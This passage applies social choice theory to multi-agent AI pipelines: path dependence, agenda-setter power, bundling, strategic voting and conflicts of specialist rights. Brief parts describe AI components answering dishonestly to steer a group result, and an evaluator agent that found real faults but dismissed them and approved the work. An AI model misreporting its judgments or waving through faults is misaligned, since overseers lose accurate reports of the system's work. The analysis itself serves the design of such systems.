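The order also matters in List and Pettit's example, where every employee opposed a pay sacrifice although majorities accepted each of the three conditions for it. Voting on the sacrifice first would have respected their unanimous opposition. But if a condition is then voted on last, the group may have to reject it even if every member accepts it. With only two conditions, as in the patch example, no order can override a unanimous vote.

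The table below shows where unanimity is at risk in several common tasks and whether a designer can remove the risk by fixing the order in advance.

| Task | Size of the largest minimal inconsistent set | Some order can overrule unanimity once there are | Can a fixed order always prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking n options | n | 4 options | Yes |
| Sorting n items into groups | n | 4 items | Yes |
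| Approving an action if and only if n conditions hold | n + 1 | 3 conditions | No |
| Choosing at most n items from a longer list | n + 1 | 3 permitted items | No |
| Dividing a budget with small units among n recipients | n | 4 recipients | No |

### How far a conflict spreads

A conflict can affect a few answers or all of them. Nehring and colleagues prove that the order can change the answer to a question if and only if its majority answer belongs to a minimal inconsistent set made up entirely of majority answers. They call a profile globally indeterminate if this holds for every question on the list. The service, patch and repairs examples are all globally indeterminate. In the repairs example, any of the four repairs can come first. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2011) note in their conference slides *Condorcet Admissibility* that three people are often enough for global indeterminacy.

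Richard McKelvey's chaos theorem of 1979 shows that majority voting is almost always globally indeterminate when the options are points in a space, such as combinations of spending on several programmes. Nehring and colleagues adapt this idea to finite lists of questions. They say a list has the McKelvey property if some profile is globally indeterminate even though reversing a single majority answer would make the majority consistent.

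Rankings have this property however many options there are. For example, ranking ten repairs takes 45 pairwise comparisons. Suppose the majority judgments fit a perfect ranking except that the bottom repair beats the top one. Reversing that one judgment would remove the conflict, but with it the majority judgments form a cycle through all ten repairs. Each repair therefore comes first under some order, and any of the 45 comparisons can go either way depending on the order.

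Grouping has the property too. Suppose majorities sort six error reports into two groups of three but also link one report in the first group to one in the second. That single link makes the majority judgments inconsistent, and the order can then change the answer for every pair, including pairs within the same group.

The result usually depends less on the order when a composite selects items from a list. Suppose it may use at most three of five tools, and each of five components votes for three. The first votes for tools 1, 2 and 3, the second for 2, 3 and 4, and so on, with tool 1 following tool 5. Each tool gets three votes out of five, so a majority supports every tool. The composite accepts the first three tools it considers and must reject the other two. Any three tools can come first, so ten selections are possible, each produced by 12 of the 120 orders. Five of these selections match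 a component's choice, and the other five, such as tools 1, 2 and 4, do not.

This profile is globally indeterminate, but the conflict is larger than in the ranking of ten repairs, because the composite must reverse two majority answers. Its effects are also more limited, because every reachable selection overrules the majority exactly twice, whereas the reachable rankings of four repairs overrule it between one and three times. If only four of the tools had majority support, the order would determine which of those four the composite leaves out, but no order would make it include the fifth.

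Being considered early is not always an advantage. Suppose the composite must choose exactly one of three tools, and each of three components favours a different one. It rejects the first two tools it considers, each by two votes to one, and then has to accept the last. Changing the order can therefore produce every permitted choice, which the slides call total indeterminacy.

In the journal version of *The Condorcet set*, Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2014) call majority inconsistency in selection and budget problems "rather tame", but selection has exceptions. If all five tools have majority support and the composite may use only four, it needs to reverse just one majority answer, though it could leave out any of the five.

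Budgets divided into small units never have the McKelvey property. Suppose three components divide 100 hours of computing time among three tasks, and the composite asks of each task whether it should get at least one hour, at least two, and so on up to 100. The components propose these divisions:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 51 | 31 | 18 | 100 |
| Component 2 | 51 | 29 | 20 | 100 |
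| Component 3 | 48 | 31 | 21 | 100 |
| Median | 51 | 31 | 20 | 102 |

The majority answers give each task its median, but the medians add up to two hours too many. The composite has to cut two hours, and the order determines which tasks lose time. Different orders can produce six divisions, and only six of the 300 questions have answers that depend on the order. In general, the number of such answers is at most the number of recipients multiplied by the surplus or shortfall, so a small surplus or shortfall affects few answers.

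A budget can still be globally indeterminate if the disagreement is large enough. If each component gave all 100 hours to a different task, the median for every task would be zero. The composite would then have 100 hours to allocate but no majority for giving any task even one hour, so every possible division would be reachable.

The service example is also about a budget, but it does have the McKelvey property, because its questions are all-or-nothing. Reversing one answer would make the majority answers consistent, yet all four answers depend on the order. Suppose instead that each extension costs 50 units, the cap is fixed at 100, and the composite asks how many units each service should get. The medians would then add up to 150, and the composite would have to reverse 50 majority answers to meet the cap. The components would disagree no more than before, but their conflict would now count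 as large instead of minimal. Whether a small conflict can affect every answer therefore depends partly on how finely the planner divides the task into questions.

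## What an agenda-setter can do, and what limits it

An agenda-setter can obtain any result in the reachable set, but some of those results might well have come about without a setter. Agenda-setter power is the difference that the chosen order makes to the result while the profile stays fixed. For an outcome the setter wants, such as a yes to one question, this power is the outcome's probability under the setter's chosen order minus its probability under an order drawn at random.

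In the service example, the composite exceeds the spending cap in 6 of the 24 orders, the ones that take the cap last. A setter who wants to overspend can therefore choose one of these orders and raise the chance of overspending from 25 per cent, under a random order, to 100 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other aims, including two from the example in which three components rank four repairs.

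| What the setter wants | Chance under a random order | Chance under the setter's order | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceed the cap | 25% | 100% | 75 points |
| Leave out households | 25% | 100% | 75 points |
| Serve households | 75% | 100% | 25 points |
| Serve only hospitals, within the cap | 0% | 0% | none |
| Put repair d first | 6% | 100% | 94 points |
| Put repair b first | 48% | 100% | 52 points |

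The setter gains most from choosing the order when few orders produce the result it wants, and gains nothing when none do. It also has to accept each result as a whole. In the service example, a setter that wants to exceed the cap must also accept all three extensions.

A random order is only a benchmark, since the setter's actual effect depends on the order the composite would otherwise have used. Moving the cap from first to last makes certain a result that was impossible, but the setter has no effect if the composite would have taken the cap last anyway.

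### How little the setter needs to know

List notes that a setter needs enough information and computing power to find the right order. Under majority voting, the order, the constraints and the majority answer to each question determine the result, so the setter need not know who gave which answer or how large the majorities were. In the service example, the setter needs only four majority answers: yes to each extension and no to exceeding the cap.

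For some aims, the setter doesn't need to know how the components will vote. Putting the cap question last can't hurt a setter who wants the composite to exceed the cap, and it may help. This is because accepting all three extensions forces a yes on the cap, while no combination of answers about the extensions forces a no. Similarly, in the patch example, a designer who prefers action can put the two conditions first, which can only favour deployment, and one who prefers caution can put deployment first, which can only favour holding the patch back.

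With rankings, the agenda-setter also needs to know the votes, perhaps from a straw poll or the log of a similar task. For example, the order that puts repair d first begins by comparing d with a, because a majority places d ahead of a. If every majority preference were reversed, that first comparison would put a ahead of d, and d could no longer come first.

### Choosing the questions

Whoever sets the order often chooses the questions as well. Vannucci (2022), in *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation*, separates an agenda's content (the options it contains) from its structure (the sequence in which a group examines them). He points out that if the group's preferences contain no cycles, structure hardly matters, but control of the content can still affect the outcome.

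Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, likewise treats choosing the propositions and choosing their order as separate problems. In his main example, the chair of a central bank wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but he knows that a majority believes they won't. He replaces that question on the agenda with two others.

| | Will the economy grow? | Does growth imply rising prices? | Will prices rise? (taken off the agenda) |
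|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The board accepts both replacements, which together imply that prices will rise. This is the discursive dilemma again, but the board never takes the vote that would have exposed it. The two answers are consistent with each other, so the board reaches them in either order.

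The same move works in the service example. If the planner drops the cap question, no component checks the cap, and the composite accepts all three extensions in every order and overspends. An engineer who reran the remaining questions in a different order would therefore find no path dependence.

A planner can also bundle several questions and ask for a single answer to them all. Suppose a composite considers three measures with no constraint between them.

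| | Help page | Live chat | Phone line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Component 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Component 3 | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes | no | no |

The order of the questions makes no difference here. But suppose the planner offers all three measures as a package, and each component accepts a package if it favours more than half of the measures in it. Components 1 and 2 then accept, so the composite adopts the chat and the phone line, even though two of the three components oppose each one. Theorists call this a bundling attack.

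Bundling can also produce results that no order could. If the planner in the service example offers hospitals and schools together or not at all, components 2 and 3 reject the package because each supports only one of the two. The composite then serves only households and stays within the cap, a result outside the reachable set. Stopping early can have a similar effect. If the planner asks about hospitals, then stops and counts every unanswered question as a no, the composite serves only hospitals.

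An agenda-setter can also influence the result through the wording of a question. Dietrich assumes that members hold the same judgments whatever else is on the list, and notes that the agenda-setter would have more opportunities for manipulation if they did not. An AI component would create such opportunities if its answer changed with the phrasing or the neighbouring questions.

### Can a voting rule resist the choice of questions?

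Dietrich asks which rules would leave a setter unable to reverse a collective judgment by changing the list. He distinguishes three levels of protection.

- Basic protection covers judgments on questions that appear on both the old list and the new one.
- Full protection also covers judgments that merely follow from the group's answers, such as the central bank's implied belief in rising prices.
- Focal protection covers explicit and implied judgments, but only those that every member shares.

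Basic protection requires the group's answer to each question to depend only on the members' answers to that question. It also requires the rules for shorter and longer lists of questions to fit together. If the group must also adopt any set of judgments on which all its members agree completely, then for tightly linked lists, such as rankings of three or more options, one member has to decide everything.

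This first result does not apply to the three patch questions, because a composite that says yes only when every component does would always answer them consistently. But suppose one component accepts only that the patch repairs the fault, and the others accept only that it leaves everything else working. The composite then rejects both conditions, which implies that neither holds, even though every component believes that at least one does. A setter could reverse that implied judgment by asking directly whether at least one condition holds, because every component would say yes.

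Focal protection rules out such reversals. For a rule that adopts any complete agreement, it is equivalent to requiring that the group's judgments always match the full set held by one of its members, though not necessarily the same member each time. Dietrich proves that adding this to basic protection makes one member a dictator on almost every list, including the patch questions. The exceptions are lists with at most two questions and lists arranged along a single scale, such as whether prices will grow by at most one per cent, at most two per cent and so on. Full protection is even more restrictive, because on any list with more than one question, either one member decides everything or the result is the same whatever anyone thinks.

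These theorems describe a setter's opportunities, not how often a setter would find a useful change to the list or want to make one. Dietrich acknowledges that setters usually work under limits. For example, the chair of a central bank can rephrase the questions about inflation but cannot take finance off the agenda.

Vannucci offers a more hopeful result for rankings. If members rank every admissible option while they are also proposing what should be on the agenda, many rules that treat members equally can resist both manipulation of the agenda's content and dishonest voting, though they occasionally produce a stalemate when preferences conflict. If the group instead settles the agenda first and then collects preferences only on the options it contains, the classic safeguard is to let the group's ranking of two options depend only on how members rank those two. But when that safeguard is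 combined with very weak requirements for responsiveness to members, the only rule left declares all options equally good, whatever the votes.

### Components can answer dishonestly

A component can upset an agenda-setter's plan by voting strategically. An example from List applies directly to the service case. Suppose the order is S, P, Q, R, which leaves out households. Component 3's preferred outcome includes both schools and households, but households have the higher priority. If it votes against schools, the composite rejects them by two votes to one and can then accept households by the same margin.

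The result matches component 3's judgment on the cap whether or not it lies. Lying also makes the result match its judgment on households, but no longer on schools, so component 3 gains only if it values households more than schools. Component 2 could also get households served by voting against hospitals, and each component would rather the other lied. If they must submit all their answers at once and both lie, the composite rejects hospitals and schools and serves only households.

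Fixing the order in advance does not prevent this. The setter can no longer choose the order, but the components gain the information they need to misreport their judgments effectively. List therefore observes that path dependence matters even when nobody can change the order.

Path dependence also does not guarantee that any single component can change the result. With nine components, three for each row of the original table, schools would win by six votes to three. One dishonest vote would only narrow the margin to five to four, so two components would have to vote dishonestly together for households to win.

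List's Theorem 6 is meant to show that no component can gain by answering dishonestly at a profile where the order of the questions makes no difference. It assumes a voting rule under which extra support never turns an acceptance into a rejection, and components that never prefer a result further from their own judgments on some questions and no closer on any other. The proof begins from the fact that, when the order makes no difference, the procedure returns the initial judgments unchanged. Each vote therefore affects only its own question, and a dishonest vote can only push that answer away from what the component believes.

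This argument has a gap, because a dishonest answer changes the profile, and the order may matter for the new profile. Suppose component 1 in the service example actually judges that only hospitals should be served, while the other two keep their original judgments. The majority then favours hospitals and households, opposes schools and keeps to the cap. These answers are consistent, so every order produces them. But if component 1 falsely reports that it favours schools, the profile becomes the original one. With the order S, P, Q, R, the composite then spends the remaining money on schools and has to refuse the households. Component 1 gains if it judges serving households to be worse than serving schools.

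The theorem therefore needs the stronger premise that the order is irrelevant both for the honest profile and for every profile that a component could create by lying. Lists whose minimal inconsistent sets have at most two members meet this condition, since the order never matters on them. For other lists, an engineer who finds that the order doesn't change the result for the recorded votes cannot infer that those votes were honest.

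### Looking ahead

Dishonest votes can weaken the agenda-setter if components know the order and can predict how the others will respond. The political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast argued in 1984 that farsighted voting limits the outcomes the agenda-setter can reach, and the service example shows how.

Suppose keeping to the cap is the first priority for all three components, and serving households is the second priority for components 2 and 3. Component 1 still favors hospitals and schools, with a slight preference for hospitals. Two of the three components then prefer "hospitals and households, within the cap" to any other permitted result. Components 2 and 3 prefer it to any result that exceeds the cap or leaves out households. Components 1 and 2 prefer it to the only remaining alternatives, which are households alone and households with schools.

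One result beats every other in a head-to-head vote. If all the components look ahead, that result will win in all 24 orders of the questions. At the last vote that could eliminate it, a majority prefers to keep it. The components foresee this at the vote before, and the same reasoning carries back to the first question. The setter therefore has no power, whereas honest voting would have let it choose among four results.

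Foresight limits the setter less when majority preferences form a cycle. For example, majorities may prefer goal x to y, y to z, and z to x. The composite first votes between two goals, then compares the winner with the third. If it starts with x and y, honest voting eliminates y and then x, so z wins. Farsighted components realise that x would lose to z in the second vote but y would beat it. The first vote is then in effect a choice between z and y, and y wins. By the same reasoning, starting with y and z leads to z, and starting with z and x leads to x. The setter can still obtain any of the three goals, but each requires a different order than under honest voting.

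To discourage strategic voting, a designer could hide the order of the questions from the components, or have each component answer every question in isolation. Either measure would make it harder for a component to find a false answer that helps it, but would remove the components' only defence against a setter who knows the votes.

### Finding the right order

Computing power limits an agenda-setter less than the number of possible orders suggests. List's Theorem 1 lets the setter search for a consistent group of majority answers that implies the answer it wants, instead of trying every order. Ten questions have 1,024 groups to check. Twenty have about a million, compared with about 2.4 quintillion orders, and a computer can search the groups quickly if each consistency check is easy.

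The number of groups still doubles with every added question. Vincent Conitzer, Jérôme Lang and Lirong Xia showed in 2009 that finding an order that controls the outcome of a series of linked votes can be computationally hard. Such results describe the worst case as the number of questions grows, so they offer little protection to a composite that settles a dozen questions, or one whose constraints are as simple as a shared budget.

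Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, study the corresponding problem for a dishonest voter. Under a premise-based procedure, working out whether a false answer would help the voter is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They caution that this theoretical hardness may not protect a procedure in practice.

Endriss and colleagues also find that computational hardness can hinder those who guard against manipulation. A designer might want to know whether a list of questions is safe, meaning that a given rule will never produce a contradiction when each member's own judgments are consistent. They find that checking this is typically harder, as far as anyone knows, than solving an NP-complete problem. The designer has to consider every profile of votes that could arise, while a setter who already knows the votes has to find an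 order for only one profile.

### What happened in human committees

People do not vote as neatly as these models assume, so controlling the agenda may not work on them. The best-known evidence on this question began with a flying club that had to decide how many aircraft to keep and of which kinds. Plott and Levine were members with preferences of their own, and in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* they describe having an opportunity to shape the agenda. Earlier discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members held strong and conflicting opinions. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote.

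Plott and Levine then studied committees in the laboratory and concluded that the club's decision was not a coincidence. The committees voted repeatedly on which of two sets of options to keep, until they reached a choice. Because members can judge a set in several ways, Plott and Levine modeled each person's decision rule as partly random. The voting procedure resembles a planner that asks first which broad approach to take and then about the details. It differs from the sequential priority procedure, which takes yes-or-no questions one at a time.

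*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) concludes that control of the agenda alone can determine a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", but that the boundaries of that range are unknown. Plott and Levine also thought their principles for predicting the influence needed improvement. The laboratory committees are stronger evidence than the flying club, where the same people designed the agenda, wanted a particular outcome and reported the result.

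The experimenters had severely restricted conversation among the members of those committees, which was one reason to doubt the results. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) reports a follow-up designed to encourage discussion, in which the agenda, the order in which the groups eliminated options, was still the predominant influence.

Other experiments let the chair control only the order of a known series of yes-or-no proposals. In Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, members traded votes in ways that favoured early proposals, whether a chair or the experimenters set the order. Chairs chose orders that suited themselves, and other members punished them only weakly, partly because chairs returned favours more often than other members did. Early proposals had an advantage because members repaid support they had already received. AI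 components that keep no memory of earlier votes could not repay favours in this way.

Casella (2008), in *Storable Votes and Agenda Order Control*, found a case where control of the sequence gave the chair almost no power. Each member had one bonus vote to use on any proposal in the series, so the chair's choice of sequence could affect when members used it. In practice, they tended to use it on the proposal they cared about most, and their payoffs were effectively the same as without the chair's control. A scarce vote linked these proposals, whereas in the service example the link is a constraint that forces later answers. Casella's finding is therefore good evidence that control of the sequence can be worthless, but it does not suggest that composites bound by earlier answers are safe.

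### An organisation's structure can work as an agenda

Options can be compared in a particular order even if nobody has announced one. In 1986 the political scientist Thomas Hammond argued that an organisation's hierarchy works as an agenda. Lower units compare some of the options and pass only their choice upwards, so the hierarchy determines which options are compared with each other at the bottom, which at the top, and which never.

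Suppose the components vote honestly at each level on the three goals in the cycle. If one department handles x and y, it recommends x, which then loses to z at the top. If it handles y and z instead, it recommends y, which loses to x. If it handles z and x, it recommends z, which loses to y. Moving one goal to a different department changes what the organisation pursues, even though no one's preferences have changed. A reorganisation made only to save money could have the same effect.

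Real departments usually have different members, which gives the designer another means of control. In *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob show that a designer can steer a group's decisions towards the designer's own preferences by arranging subcommittees, their chairs' powers and their voting rules. In their experiments, the group's choice was close to what they predicted from the core, the set of outcomes that no coalition has the power to replace with one its members prefer. The participants thought the mechanism was fair, so people's satisfaction with an agenda is poor evidence that its designer had little influence.

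## Where an order comes from in an AI pipeline, and when the theory applies

List's theorems concern the order in which a composite settles its questions. A hierarchy of departments fixes a different order, the one in which an organisation compares its options. AI pipelines contain two more orders that can also change a result. The theorems do not cover any of these other three orders.

### Four orders that are easy to confuse

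Suppose three components are choosing among repairs a, b and c for the payment software, on a limited budget. Four things in this task could come in a different order.

| What changes places | Example | How the result can change |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The composite settles the budget before or after it picks a repair | Earlier answers force later ones |
| Speakers | Component 1 answers a question before or after component 2 | Components that read earlier answers change their own |
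| Passages of text | The description of repair a stands above or below that of repair b in the prompt | A model gives some positions more weight than others |
| Options | Repair a meets repair b first, or repair c first | An option that loses early never meets those it would have beaten |

An engineer can isolate the effect of question order by recording every initial judgment and rerunning the procedure in another order, without calling any model again. Such a rerun cannot show the effects of speaking order or text position, because those change the judgments themselves.

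List cites 1973 work by Charles Plott on the order of options. This order is closer to the order of questions, but the two can still lead to different winners. If majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, a knockout that starts with x and y ends with z as the winner. A composite that settles questions could also start with x and y but then ask about y and z, which a knockout cannot do because y is already out. The two answers imply that x is better than z, so x comes first and the vote for z over x has no effect.

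In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied a model that reads the opinions of five others before it answers. They shuffled the opinions so that position in the prompt would not bias the model. Each trial had only one question, so any influence the opinions had was not path dependence in List's sense.

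### Who fixes the order of questions

Sometimes a person writes the workflow in advance. In a March 2026 account of building whole applications, Anthropic describes a system of three agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator tries out the running application. The designer put the specification first, then a contract on what counts as "done" for the next piece of work, then the code and the tests. The planner divided the work into pieces, turning a one-sentence request for a retro game maker into 16 features spread over ten rounds of work. The designer and the planner therefore shared the agenda-setter's role.

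The designer also told the planner to leave technical details open, fearing that an early mistake would carry through everything built on it. When a more capable model became available, the designer removed the rounds. That left the order of work to the generator, and no written workflow records it.

In other systems, a planner splits up the task and sets the order of the parts while the system runs. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that receives a query, forms a strategy and starts three to five subagents in parallel. It reads their findings, then decides whether to start more or change the strategy. The theory is hard to apply here because it compares different orders of the same questions. If later questions depend on what earlier searches found, a different start may lead to different questions. The lead agent then has power over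 which questions are asked as well as their order.

A planner can also learn how to split up tasks. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) presents a model that divides a complex task into parts and runs them concurrently. According to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, training improves only this orchestrator, while the subagents that carry out the parts stay frozen. Kimi measures performance by adding up, stage by stage, the orchestrator's steps and those of the slowest subagent. This measure favours an order that saves time, regardless of which propositions come first.

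Dependencies between subtasks can narrow the choice of order. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how the coding company Cursor had agents build a web browser. In an early version, one agent made a dependency graph, a chart of which tasks must wait for others, so that agents could do the rest in parallel.

A graph like this usually permits several orders, but it can still fix the result. In the patch example, deployment seems to depend on the two conditions, so a planner would naturally put it last. That leaves two of the six orders, and the composite deploys the patch in both. In the service example, a planner might reason that nobody can know the cost before choosing the extensions, and put the cap last. Six of the 24 orders remain, and the composite overspends in all of them. If the planner instead thought that a budget must precede any spending, six other orders would remain,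 and the composite would never overspend. Both graphs determine which propositions have priority, even though they look like technical facts about the task. List and Pettit found no independent way to decide priority, and a dependency graph does not provide one.

When subtasks run in parallel, any part of the order that the graph doesn't fix may depend on which worker finishes first. In Cursor's final browser design, each worker reports to a planner when it is done, so one slow compilation could determine which answer arrives first. The order can then affect the result even though no person or model chose it.

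### Three conditions for the theory to apply

List's results describe a pipeline only if it meets three conditions:

- The components' initial judgments stay the same whatever the order.
- Earlier answers bind later ones.
- The composite detects contradictions and resolves them in favour of its earlier answers.

#### Initial judgments that do not change with the order

Software can come closer than a committee to judging each question on its own, because a designer can put each question to a model in a fresh session that contains no earlier answers.

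Existing systems meet the condition only in part. Lin reports that Cursor's workers do not communicate with one another and each works on its own copy of the code. But a copy made later in the project will contain other workers' finished code and the decisions built into it. Where models do read each other's opinions, the condition can fail badly. Ko and colleagues found that a model became less accurate as more of its peers argued for a wrong answer. Anthropic also reports that agents behave differently between runs even with identical prompts. A single pair of runs therefore cannot show whether the order or chance changed the result.

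If initial judgments depend on earlier answers, the order may still matter, but the usual sign of it, an overruled vote, can disappear. Suppose the components in the service example receive the composite's earlier answers and adjust their votes to fit. If the cap comes first, the composite decides against exceeding it and then approves hospitals and schools. No money is left, so all three components vote against households. If the cap comes last, the composite has already approved all three extensions, so all three components vote to exceed it. The two results are the same as before, but neither log contains an overruled vote.

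The order could also matter in cases where, according to the theory, it cannot. A model that has just approved two requests might judge a third more strictly, even if no constraint links them. Theorem 1 rules out such an effect only if the model's judgments stay the same whatever the order.

Anthropic also uses the term "path dependency" in its account, to mean that early discoveries steer an investigation in one direction. It credits separate subagents with reducing this effect. Separate subagents do help keep initial judgments independent, but their findings can still conflict when the lead agent combines them, and List's kind of path dependence can arise at that point.

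#### Earlier answers that bind

Cursor deliberately moved away from binding answers. Lin reports that when a planner laid out everything in advance, some agents went in counterproductive directions and could not correct themselves until the next round. A later version encouraged agents to challenge assumptions at any time, and in the final design, planners keep making decisions as reports come in.

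In other designs, earlier decisions bind later steps more tightly. In the application builder that Anthropic describes, the generator and evaluator agree on the contract before the generator writes any code. Cursor's newer system, from July 2026, recorded decisions in shared design documents. Code that relied on a decision carried a reference to the document, and the compiler checked that reference, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Actions in the outside world bind most tightly, because replanning cannot undo them once, for example, an email has been sent.

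The order can still matter when the composite is allowed to revise its answers. Suppose the composite in the service example always accepts the majority's answer to the new question and, if that creates a contradiction, reverses its oldest answer. The contradiction appears only at the fourth question, so the composite reverses its answer to the first. An agenda-setter who wants to exceed the cap would now put the question about the cap first instead of last.

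If the composite then reopens the answer it reversed, the majority still supports the original answer. Restoring that answer displaces the next oldest one, and the composite cycles through all four results without settling. Its decision depends on when it stops, so whoever declares the work finished gains the power that the agenda-setter had. Willison (2026) notes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that in an early version of Cursor's system, a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. In the research system, the lead agent makes that decision.

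Replanning removes path dependence if the composite discards its earlier answers and works out a new set from all the votes, using a rule that ignores when each answer came.

#### Contradictions settled in favour of the past

Large systems can produce conflicting answers without detecting the conflict. In one such failure, which Cursor calls "split-brain design", two planners unaware of each other implement the same concept differently in different parts of the code. The Decoder reports that when Cursor had an older swarm of agents rebuild the database engine SQLite, one run produced three separate SQL packages. The old swarm also accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts, but that figure does not count contradictions in List's sense. A merge conflict arises when agents make competing edits to the same code, and two files can implement opposite decisions without causing one.

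Components meant to find faults can also let them through. Anthropic reports that in early runs of the application builder, the evaluator identified real problems but then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Cursor deliberately accepted some faults in the browser project because requiring fully correct code before every commit, or saved change, had severely slowed the work. Lin preferred a small, steady error rate with a clean-up pass before release.

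A composite that keeps its contradictions has no path dependence in List's sense, because it records the initial judgment on every question, whatever the order. In the service example, it would approve all three extensions and also refuse to exceed the cap. Order can matter again when the composite acts. If the program that launches services reads only the list of approved extensions, it launches all three. If it checks the cap before each launch, it stops after two, and the order determines which two.

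Working in batches can produce the same contradiction. Suppose the composite settles hospitals and schools, then sends out the questions about households and the cap together. The first two answers do not determine either of the others, so the votes decide both: yes to households and no to exceeding the cap. Each answer passes the consistency check, but together they violate the constraint. To guarantee consistency, the composite has to check the answers within a batch against one another, so it must again choose which to accept first.

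Some systems resolve conflicts without favouring earlier decisions. In Cursor's newer swarm, a neutral agent resolved merge conflicts. If a similar arbiter saw all four answers in the service example at once, with no record of which came first, the order of the questions would have no effect, and the arbiter would decide which of the four majorities to overrule.

The application builder fits List's model most closely. Within a round of work, the contract comes first, and the evaluator sends the code back if it falls below the threshold on any criterion. The model is a much looser fit for a swarm that revises its plans and tolerates errors, at least until the swarm does something it cannot undo.

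### When each question goes to one specialist

In most of these systems, the planner gives each question to one component, perhaps because that component has the right tools or instructions, and accepts its answer without a vote. For example, the composite's initial judgment on security is the security specialist's answer.

List's Theorem 1 still applies, however the initial judgments arise. The order can reverse some answer if and only if the specialists' answers are jointly inconsistent. Theorem 5 does not apply directly, because it requires equal weights and a single voting rule, while specialist assignment gives one component all the weight on some questions and none on the others.

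Whether the order can affect the outcome when specialists answer the questions depends on how the planner divides the questions among them. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, say that a member has a right over a question if the group always adopts that member's answer to it. They call a system of rights consistent if members' answers within their own areas are always consistent with one another, provided each member's answers are coherent. Suppose the specialists' areas cover every question. Theorem 1 then implies that the system of rights is consistent if and only if the order never affects the outcome, whatever coherent judgments the specialists hold.

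This can be harder than it sounds, because even two linked questions can produce a conflict. Suppose extending the service to hospitals requires a security review. The product specialist says yes to the hospitals, and the security specialist says no to the review. If the composite settles the hospitals first, it must conduct the review. If it settles the review first, it must leave out the hospitals. Majority votes could not conflict in this way if each component's answers were consistent, because any two majorities share a component. The two specialists are separate components, so replacing votes with expertise can create path dependence where there was none.

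### Expert rights against unanimity

Specialist assignment can also lead a composite to overrule a judgment that all its components share. Dietrich and List derive this by generalising the economist Amartya Sen's "liberal paradox" of 1970. Sen showed that giving individuals the final say over their private affairs can conflict with respecting preferences that everyone shares.

This happens in a short pipeline based on the patch example, with component 1 removed and the other two components made specialists. The repair specialist decides P, whether the patch repairs the fault. The regression specialist decides Q, whether the patch leaves everything else working. Both vote on R, whether to deploy, and the policy is still to deploy if and only if P and Q hold.

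| | P: repairs the fault | Q: leaves the rest working | R: is to be deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair specialist | yes (decides) | no | no |
| Regression specialist | no | yes (decides) | no |
| Initial judgment | yes | yes | no |

Each specialist approves of its own area but doubts the other's, so both oppose deployment. The composite cannot follow each specialist on its own area and also follow their shared opposition to deployment. Under the sequential priority procedure, which of these judgments is overridden depends on which question comes last.

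| Question settled last | Result | Judgment overruled |
|---|---|---|
| R | The patch passes both conditions, and the composite deploys it | Both specialists' no to deployment |
| Q | The composite holds the patch back because it breaks something else | The regression specialist's yes on Q |
| P | The composite holds the patch back because it does not repair the fault | The repair specialist's yes on P |

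Under majority voting with an odd number of components, no order of the patch questions can overrule a unanimous judgment. When specialists decide the questions instead, a planner that checks the conditions before it considers deployment does overrule one. The planner may never detect this, because a pipeline of this kind would normally ask the repair specialist only about the repair. Cursor's workers include concerns and feedback in their reports, so the planner may learn of their doubts about other questions.

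The theorem behind the example covers many other lists of questions. Dietrich and List call two propositions conditionally dependent if one of them or its negation conflicts with the other or its negation once certain further propositions hold, although each is compatible with those further propositions alone. P and Q are conditionally dependent because they cannot both be true if the composite rejects R. A list is connected if every two propositions on it are conditionally dependent. For a connected list, no procedure can do all of the following:

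- accept every profile of complete and consistent judgments;
- give at least two members the final say on at least one question each;
- adopt every judgment that all members share;
- always produce consistent results.

The proof constructs a profile like the one in the table. Suppose one member has the right to decide p, another has the right to decide q, and p and q cannot both be true if everything in a set of propositions Y is true. The first member accepts p and all of Y, the second accepts q and all of Y, and every other member accepts one of these two combinations. Each member is consistent, but the group must accept p and q because of the two members' rights, and Y because everyone accepts it, so its judgments are inconsistent. The same argument works if the rights belong to two separate teams, each of which decides its question whenever its members agree. Frederik Herzberg later extended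 the paradox to members who report probabilities, so having models report degrees of confidence instead of yes or no does not remove the conflict.

A composite can avoid the conflict if at least one component always defers to the specialists in their own areas. If the regression specialist accepted the repair specialist's yes on P, it would also accept deployment, and there would be no unanimous opposition to overrule. If the system of rights is consistent, the conflict also disappears when some component forms no judgments that could clash with the specialists' answers. If that component were the repair specialist, it would have no opinion on Q, or on deploying a patch that it thinks repairs the fault. A worker that knows only its own task is roughly in this position, and it cannot warn anyone about the plan as a whole.

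Another solution is to give specialists areas with no links between them, even indirect ones. Dietrich and List compare this to people living on separate islands and think such cases are rare. In 2025, Anthropic considered tasks with many dependencies between agents a poor fit for multi-agent systems. If the areas remain linked, a designer can give a specialist authority only when its decision doesn't conflict with other rights or with a unanimous judgment. The sequential priority procedure also makes authority conditional, but more crudely, by letting a specialist decide its question only if earlier answers have left it open.

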